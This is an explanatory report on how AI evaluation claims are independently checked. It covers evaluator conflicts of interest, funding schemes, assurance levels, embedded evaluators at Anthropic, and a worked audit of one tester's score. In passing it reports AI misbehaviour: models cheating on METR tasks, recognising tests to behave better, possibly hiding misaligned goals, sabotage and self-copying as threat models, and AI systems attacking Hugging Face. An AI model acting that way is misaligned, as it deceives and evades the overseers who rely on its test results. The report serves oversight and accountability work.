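The original tester should check first, because nobody else can do it as cheaply. But testers want their results confirmed, and someone who missed an ambiguity when writing a question will probably miss it again. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, says that organisations may likewise judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

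Developers have the best evidence because often only they can see which version of a model answered, what its hidden reasoning contained and whether the test questions were in its training data. But they also profit from high scores. An outside tester can ask the developer for facts, such as whether the model changed between two dates, and publish the reply, without letting the developer decide whether the claim holds. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to check closely, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate what they found.

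Volunteers can do excellent work, as the three MIT undergraduates did. Stanford HAI argues that outsiders also bring a wider range of expertise, which better reflects the many ways people use AI. A property lawyer may notice a mistake in a test about leases that nobody at an AI company would. But volunteers don't have to finish, and the students published with most of their marking undone. Journals can demand data and declarations of interest, and can still correct or retract a paper years later. But reviewers usually read a paper without re-running its experiments, and journal review revealed none of the errors in the four cases described earlier.

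A benchmark owner can test for contamination by running hidden tasks, but can check only claims about its own benchmark. Specialist evaluators such as METR cover more ground, and developers sometimes let them test models before release. But there are few of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Evaluators could also lose their access, since safety testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

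Government institutes don't need a company's money and can handle hazardous material that a private tester should not have, but they are vulnerable to political pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Institutes are also cautious about what their results mean. UK AISI, for example, considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

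Audit firms have long experience of examining records, and in some fields they can be liable for false assurance. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues for using them in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if companies had to buy it, but she concedes that neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Liability may also narrow what auditors are willing to examine. One contributor to the NTIA report thought auditors who could be liable should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. On that view, they would be better suited to checking whether a score came from a particular run than to judging whether the model is competent at the work.

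### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize also offers a standing service, ARC Prize Verified, which uses hidden tasks to certify scores on its own puzzles. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* says the foundation started the service because readers could not fairly compare the ARC-AGI scores that companies were advertising at product launches and when raising money, since the companies had chosen their own data and prompts.

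ARC Prize does not verify most scores. Anyone can submit a result to its Community Leaderboard, but submissions get only a light review, and ARC Prize tells readers to assume that it has not verified them. Its board chooses a few extraordinary results to check and consults an academic panel when it wants a second opinion. Only open-source submissions qualify for this check, so entrants must publish everything needed to run the system, not just the model file. The system must start with one click, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize staff read the code, swap in the hidden tasks and run the system from their own accounts.

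ARC Prize has a different route for commercial models. It chooses which to test, and requires the provider to have gross revenue above $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with that many paying customers needs a model that works in general, and so is less likely to have tuned it to one benchmark. A small company that keeps its system private therefore can't qualify by either route.

ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score that it verifies, though it may refuse. An entrant who had spent $10,000 on a full run would still be at least $7,500 out of pocket. The fund rewards only high scores, so somebody who spends the same money showing that a famous score was too high gets nothing.

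ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, including some whose models it tests. Five AI companies helped pay for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize names its donors and promises they have no influence over what it tests, how it tests, or when it publishes. It must publish results within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public. Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles, and previous or pending jobs at a company whose models ARC Prize tests, and must stay out of decisions about that company. The academic panel reviews the policy, but not every result. These are good rules, but outsiders mostly have to trust ARC Prize to follow them.

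ARC Prize checked HRM after the model had become famous. An individual without backing or an audience can't count on getting a check. ARC Prize advises people it turns down to test on the public tasks, describe the data and method, and say clearly that the score is unverified. A tester with a claim about office leases can't use the service, because it covers only ARC Prize's own puzzles. I know of no equivalent service for claims in general.

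### What independence means in practice

The FrontierMath case shows how an undisclosed funder can damage trust in a good test. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, released this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had scored below 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

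Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test. In January 2025, after one contributor's complaint spread online, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group should have been more open. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced in December. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. None of this shows that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April, but this result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the version, computing budget and set of problems all differed. The lasting harm was that readers in December had to judge a startling score without knowing who had paid for the test.

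A wider dispute broke out in September 2026. OpenAI's AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, and METR had helped investigate. Anthropic then promised evaluators such as METR the kind of access its own employees have. Critics objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity, and rich supporters have paid for much of the research on AI safety.

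Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving, the main charitable funder in the field, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

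Other critics pointed to similar links. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the funders and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, and asked whether the public would accept such an arrangement from oil or tobacco companies. Curi reported that one of the lead Hugging Face investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a more partisan attack. It compared evaluators to a "censorship industry" and cited the METR chief executive's support for open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether METR measures models correctly.

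METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. It had also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

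The replies answer the charge of direct payment better than the charge of close ties. But the critics' theories predict different errors, since an evaluator who wants to please a company would play down its models' risks, whereas one who fears AI would play them up. Both motives can lead evaluators to overstate capabilities, because a company likes its model to look powerful and a worried evaluator may be quick to believe that it is. Readers can look for published tasks, logs and failed attempts, and for someone with different sympathies who got the same result. Studying evaluators' marriages won't settle whether a result is biased.

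Free access is harder to judge than cash. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges points out is worth a lot of money. METR has accepted it for years, as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* acknowledges. Testers need access, though, and buying it would mean paying the company under test. But a company could withdraw free access after a bad result. Access is less of a favour when the company has to give it. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

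Evaluators' past and future jobs also matter. The checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, covers whether staff work for the company "simultaneously" with the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that this misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the talks, so METR had not hidden them. The fault lay in the checklist, and ARC Prize's rule on previous and pending jobs would have covered the case.

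A reply to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* on the discussion site LessWrong defends such moves as common in regulation. They are, but that is a reason to disclose them and set a waiting period, as OpenAI now does for its outside assessors. Shares are simpler, because an evaluator can sell them or stay out of the evaluation. But former employees often can't sell for some time, and an AI company can also own shares in an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has that stake, a competitor of OpenAI owns part of one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid it.

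A developer that controls the scope of an assessment can undermine even an evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), an industry publication, describes an approach in which developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics found the programme much narrower. Assessors could not read the company's internal messages, and one group had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees whom the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen access over time.

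The last requirement is freedom to publish. OpenAI's assessors can publish after the company has removed confidential information, and Anthropic can also require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is reasonable, since a report could otherwise help criminals or competitors. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI withholds something from Apollo, Apollo can at least tell readers that its access was limited.

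Most individual testers choose their own tasks and publish without asking anyone, so they do well on scope and publication. Their conflicts are more ordinary:

| Tie | How it can arise for an individual | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Free credits, sponsorship, or income from viral posts | Who paid for access and what the tester earns from the result |
| Jobs | Work for a rival, or an application to the developer | Relevant jobs and applications in the past four years |
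| Shares | A direct holding in an AI company | The company, and whether the holding is large for the tester |
| Scope | Early access on condition of testing only certain features | The conditions, and what they ruled out |
| Publication | A developer's right to see or delay the post | Who saw it first and what changed |

The four-year figure comes from *PNAS*. Bak-Coleman quotes a good test for borderline cases from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less.

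### Who pays, and who checks the checkers

The simplest arrangement is for the company under test to pay. In September 2026, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. This is in tension with Anthropic's own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which say that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, but says neither is available yet.

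*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Each large AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would switch to assessing a different company after a set period. The proposal draws on the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud.

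With a pool, companies would no longer pay their assessors directly, but they would still supply most of the money and could threaten to stop. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new assessor must learn how the company's systems work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that companies could no longer choose a lenient one. Private auditors would do the audits under government oversight, out of concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence, and a company that expects a bad report could decline to opt in.

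Accreditation deals with the quality of auditors, not their pay. An accreditation body examines a firm's competence and impartiality before recognising its certificates, and keeps checking afterwards. For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and risk procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work.

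A company could hold such a certificate and still publish a wrong benchmark score, because the auditor examines how the company manages AI, not whether model M solves 70% of tasks. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, fits capability claims better. Either would be far too expensive for a hobbyist.

Somebody also has to check the accreditation bodies. They evaluate one another through international associations such as IAF, which has joined a consortium on AI. No final authority oversees this system, so checkers at every level need to leave evidence that outsiders can inspect. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Testing laboratories in other fields also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. For AI, an organiser could give several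 checkers the same saved outputs, with a few planted errors, and publish how many each checker found. That would reveal more about a checker's skill than a certificate does, and it would cost little.

### Which claims deserve a costly check?

None of these schemes would pay for checking an ordinary person's claim, and most such claims don't need it. A rough estimate of what a check is worth is:

value of a check = chance the claim is wrong × chance the check would reveal it in time × loss avoided

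Suppose a property company is about to buy a lease-review system because of a published score. If the score is wrong, the company will lose $150,000. It estimates a 30% chance that the score is wrong, and an 80% chance that a re-run on its own leases would reveal the error. The check is worth about 0.3 × 0.8 × $150,000, or $36,000, so a price of $5,000 is easy to justify. The company should pay for the check, since it gets the benefit.

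Now suppose that 1,000 people would each lose $50 by relying on the same claim. The total loss would be $50,000 and the check is worth $12,000, still well above its $5,000 cost. But it is worth only $12 to each person, so none of them will pay for it alone. Checking claims like this is the best use of pooled or public money.

| | Few people rely on the claim | Many people rely on the claim |
|---|---|---|
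| **An error would do little harm** | The tester re-reads the questions and answers, and publishes the files | Volunteers read the files, and a benchmark owner re-runs the test if it can |
| **An error would do serious harm** | Whoever is relying on the claim pays for a re-run on their own tasks | A specialist evaluator or government institute runs new tests with pooled or public money, and the developer supplies logs |

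The chance that a claim is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. The estimate should be higher if the result is surprising, the tester reports only one run, the logs are missing, or somebody profits from the score. A quick check can improve the estimate before anyone pays for an expensive one. If an hour spent reviewing the test questions shows that a tenth of them have no answer, the claim has already failed and a re-run isn't worth paying for.

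A fund that followed only this formula would keep checking famous and suspicious claims, and nobody would learn how often ordinary ones are wrong. It could set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget for checking randomly chosen claims. Later checkers could then start from a measured error rate instead of a guess like the 30% above.

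## How is an independent audit structured?

Once someone decides to audit a claim, the auditor and the audited party have to agree on how to do it. AI audits have no standard procedure yet, but a thorough one goes through roughly these stages: agreement and scope, criteria, access, evidence gathering, testing, draft findings, factual review, conclusion, publication and follow-up.

METR's early 2026 review of an Anthropic safety report went through nearly all the steps of an independent audit. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself to outside computers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both Anthropic's conclusion and the argument for it. The review was less than a full audit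 because METR mostly examined documents and did not inspect the company's systems, but it shows where an audit can go wrong.

### From agreement to follow-up

An audit starts with a written agreement about which claims the auditor will examine, what the auditor can see, who pays and who controls publication. The audited party can distort the result at this point by offering only its best work for inspection. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness". A developer has many versions of a model in use, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor can correctly find that the public version is well controlled and still miss a riskier one. An individual tester could distort an audit in the same way by submitting only the best of five studies.

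Anthropic set most of the scope of METR's review by writing the report. It could also veto the review's publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

The criteria define what the evidence has to show. A company that chooses them can pick ones it already meets. An auditor, like a tester, needs to settle the criteria before seeing the evidence. METR rated each of Anthropic's claims on whether the company had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. Separate ratings let an auditor report that a conclusion is probably right but the argument for it is weak, as METR did several times. METR also complained that Anthropic had never specified how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave to count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, nobody can say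 what result would have disproved the claim.

METR got the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and answers to more than two dozen questions. All this non-public evidence came from Anthropic, which could have left things out. An auditor can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists, but it can at least report refusals. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

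An auditor needs to trace summaries back to the original records. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own was a survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic published when it released the model. Three of the 16 had at first said such a replacement was likely within three months, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might also have pressured them.

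Next, the auditor runs its own tests. METR already had results for Opus 4.6 on its software tasks. It had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because the set-up and METR's methods for detecting cheating differed. Tests can also mislead if the model recognises them and behaves better than usual. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over whether the company had investigated closely enough if Opus 4.6 could tell that the test scenarios were artificial. METR thought it had not. A company that sees an auditor's tasks can also distort later results by training its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend secure test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests.

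METR sent Anthropic its draft findings on 25 February, two weeks after receiving the report. The audited party should get a chance to correct factual errors, because auditors misread things. But this stage can turn into a negotiation in which the company argues findings away or rewords the criticized sentence without fixing the problem. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, with a list of what it had removed. In its summary, METR (2026) advised readers to use the first version, which covers the report as originally received. Any auditor could publish both versions and a list of removals with almost no extra work.

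Readers still can't judge some of METR's changes. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. This helped persuade METR to downgrade its concern from significant to minor.

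METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR's confidence in its conclusion also rested partly on evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

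Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR, which had read all five, thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and would not much improve the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought part of one passage could have been public. METR also said the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic checked METR's own review before publication, which led to one change. The description of a minor issue was reworded because it revealed too much about the model's training.

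During follow-up, somebody checks whether the audited party fixed the problems and whether the conclusion still holds. For example, a follow-up would check whether Anthropic expanded its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly all use, as METR had recommended. Follow-up is easy to neglect because the company has its result and the auditor has moved on. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them no longer holds, such as when the company changes the model.

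Later reviews can also show whether a problem recurs. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report from February, on the risk that models would automate research. It again found that a staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic wrote this report before METR published its March recommendations, so the repeated weakness doesn't show that the company ignored them.

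### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much work supports its conclusion. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose do the same for audits of AI companies:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and evidence | Conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
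| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several model versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule" | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
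| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | "The company has made no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the computer chips, surprise inspections, several separate teams | "The company is keeping to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Entirely new methods of evasion |

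The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, the conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

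A higher level doesn't mean that the company is safer. An auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they regarded AAL-1 as the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they stand to gain from more auditing, although they also propose a body to oversee the auditors.

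METR's quick test of Claude Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, in June 2026 resembles the bottom of this scale. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little other information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, so the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends from earlier models and on what Anthropic had told it.

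The sabotage review doesn't fit neatly into any level. METR read an unredacted safety argument, which Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-2, but METR had only about three weeks and did not reproduce Anthropic's tests. Audits will often be more thorough in some respects than in others, so an auditor should report the time, access and methods as well as a level.

### What the outside assessment is for

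The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by re-running its tests, reviewing their design or examining the reasoning from results to conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the assessor tests the same safety claim with different methods. In supplementation, the developer brings in expertise or staff it lacks, such as biologists to design a test about dangerous viruses.

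By this scheme, METR's sabotage review was mainly confirmation, and its test of Mythos 5 was closer to a robustness assessment. Each kind of check misses different errors. A reviewer who examines a test's design on paper won't notice a bug that appears only when the test runs. A reviewer who examines the reasoning relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they actually work. An assessor who re-runs the developer's test can repeat a flaw in its design, and first needs a near-identical model and complete instructions, which the Forum admits are often difficult to get.

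Supplementation may greatly improve a developer's testing, but it isn't an audit, because the outsiders help produce the evidence and nobody checks it. A company that says outside experts "took part in" its safety tests should say which of the three kinds of assessment it means. The scheme counts a two-day confirmation and a six-month one as the same kind of assessment, so readers also need something like the AALs to judge how much confidence to place in a result.

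Neither scheme covers a particular evaluator's ties to the company in detail. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is more useful for this. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the group's launch, promised "a new standard for independent evaluations". Evaluators can complete the AEF-1 checklist during the agreement stage and add any ties its questions don't cover.

### Evaluators inside the company

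In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whereas an ordinary auditor visits, asks for documents and leaves. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

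The proposal is the first step in a plan to slow the advance of AI so that safety work can keep up. If companies promise to slow down, someone has to confirm that they do. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) also highlights Amodei's concession about a weakness in Anthropic's long public reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator working on site can find records that the company would not have thought to send or would have preferred to withhold.

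Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the arrangement and called on governments to require other companies to adopt it. By mid-October, six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, company equipment and access to internal tools.

Critics doubt that this is real oversight. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent, but the commitment is voluntary and the company could end it. Working together every day could also strengthen the social ties that Gyges and others already criticise, and evaluators may come to share the company's assumptions and find it awkward to criticise people they know well.

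The first major report under the new access, METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, also drew attention to redaction. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason fits its wish to slow the industry down, but without that evidence readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust, which makes the doubts about METR's independence more serious.

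One safeguard is that METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. By contrast, METR's pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Anthropic has also given up the veto it held in March, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

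Anthropic is using other evaluators, including SecureBio, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. When several evaluators see the same evidence, it is harder for one of them to be lenient with the company. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. Such a law would answer Gyges's objection about authority if it stopped companies from ending the evaluators' access. It would not by itself give METR more staff or weaken its social ties.

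METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic while working under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed their early warning threshold. This is modest evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. It doesn't show whether METR would have published a much more damaging finding, or whether Anthropic would then have kept METR as an evaluator.

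### An audit of one person's test

The AALs are meant for companies and don't apply directly to an individual tester. But a small study may fit in one folder, so an auditor can examine it far more completely than they could examine a company.

Suppose an outside tester says that model M solved 35 of 50 private tasks. Each task gives M a small company's accounts with one planted error, which M has to find and explain. Marking one answer takes half an hour.

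The tester and the auditor first agree on the exact claim that a named version of M solved 35 of these 50 tasks on 9 November 2026, with one attempt at each. They also agree that a change of more than five tasks would be enough to reject the score. The tester may correct factual mistakes in the draft report but can't veto it, and the auditor may disclose any refusal to hand over evidence. For criteria, they use the relevant STREAM questions on reporting and the guidance on running the test from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

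The auditor then asks for the following evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| The 50 tasks and correct answers, with a hash published before the run | Confirms that every task has an answer and that nobody has changed or removed any |
| Prompts, settings and harness code | Looks for leaked answers and extra attempts |
| All logs, including trial and abandoned runs | Recounts the passes and checks whether M looked anything up |
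| The provider's usage records, which the tester opens while the auditor watches | Compares dates, model version and number of requests with the logs |
| The original marks and any changes to the marking rules | Checks whether the rules changed after the tester saw the score |
| The source of each task and a list of everyone who has seen it | Searches for published copies |
| A statement of the tester's interests | Includes it in the report |

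The provider's usage records are particularly valuable because the tester didn't write them. If the logs show 70 requests and the provider billed for 400, the auditor should ask about the other 330. They may be from unrelated work on the same account. The tester could also have made extra runs from a second account, which the auditor can't reliably rule out.

**Re-grading.** The auditor draws 14 of the 35 passes and 6 of the 15 failures at random, after the tester has handed over all the files. An accountant who doesn't know the original marks grades these 20 answers, which takes about ten hours. If six of the 35 passes were wrong, the chance that the sample would miss all of them is

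(21/35) × (20/34) × (19/33) × (18/32) × (17/31) × (16/30) ≈ 3%.

If six of the 15 failures were marked wrongly, the sample would miss all six about 2% of the time. If the accountant agrees with all 20 marks, the auditor can be fairly sure that neither the passes nor the failures contain more than five errors. A clean sample does not prove that exactly 35 answers passed, because it would miss a single wrong pass 60% of the time. If the accountant finds even one error, the auditor has all 50 answers re-graded.

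**Repeat runs.** After a short trial to check the set-up, the auditor runs all 50 tasks three more times, using the tester's harness and the auditor's own account. Suppose M solves 20 of the tasks about half the time and gets the same result on the other 30 every time. The gap between one run and the average of three would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 tasks, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than five. If the repeats average 27, the tester may have been lucky, may have published the best of several runs, or may have tested a version that the provider has since changed. The task-by-task results and usage records may show which of these happened.

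The auditor also runs the tasks once with a reworded prompt. A second accountant could write 20 new tasks of the same kind, but a score on 20 tasks would reveal only a large drop in performance, not a modest one, because at a true success rate of 70% the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

The tester gets a week to comment on the draft. Like METR, the auditor publishes a list of any findings that change as a result. If everything checks out, the signed conclusion might read:

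> The tester's records support the claim that M solved 35 of these 50 tasks on 9 November 2026. An accountant re-graded 20 answers without seeing the original marks and gave each the same mark, so an error of more than five tasks is unlikely. In three repeats, M solved 33, 36 and 32 tasks. The auditor relied on the tester's word that she made no runs from other accounts and that nobody else had seen the tasks. The conclusion covers this version of M, these tasks and this set-up.

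The auditor could not sign several broader statements that readers might want:

| Statement | Why the auditor could not sign it |
|---|---|
| "M can find 70% of errors in company accounts" | The tester chose the tasks. Even if they were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 81% |
| "M had never seen these tasks" | Only the developer could search the training data |
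| "M cannot solve the other 15" | The tester allowed one attempt with one set-up |
| "M is better than its rivals" | Nobody tested the rivals |
| "M is safe to use for auditing accounts" | The test did not measure false alarms or the cost of missed errors |

Financial auditors have three standard ways to report a less favourable result, and all three would work here. If the records support the count except for two tasks with no correct answer, the auditor can give a qualified opinion that names the exception. If the tester replaced ten failed tasks after seeing the score, the auditor should give an adverse opinion, which means the claim is wrong as stated. If the tester deleted the original logs, the auditor should issue a disclaimer, meaning there is too little evidence for any opinion. In that case, the auditor could still publish the three repeat runs, but as new results rather than confirmation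 of the old one.

The audit would take about a working week, including a day or so to read the tasks and another for the logs. If an accounting firm that plans to rely on M wants stronger evidence, the auditor can commission secret tasks and run the test without the tester. Then nobody has to trust the tester's word about other accounts or who has seen the questions.

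## What do laws and company terms demand of outside testers, and allow them?

None of the main AI laws, bills and accords requires anyone to check an individual's claim about a model, so an audit of one person's test happens only if the tester agrees to it. They place duties on developers, mostly the largest ones. Outside testers face more risk from older, general laws and from the terms they accept when they open an account.

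### Which companies need an outside assessment?

The European Union, California and New York have passed rules on advanced AI, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

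| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | Who would assess them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risk | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary since July 2025, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Nobody has to, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
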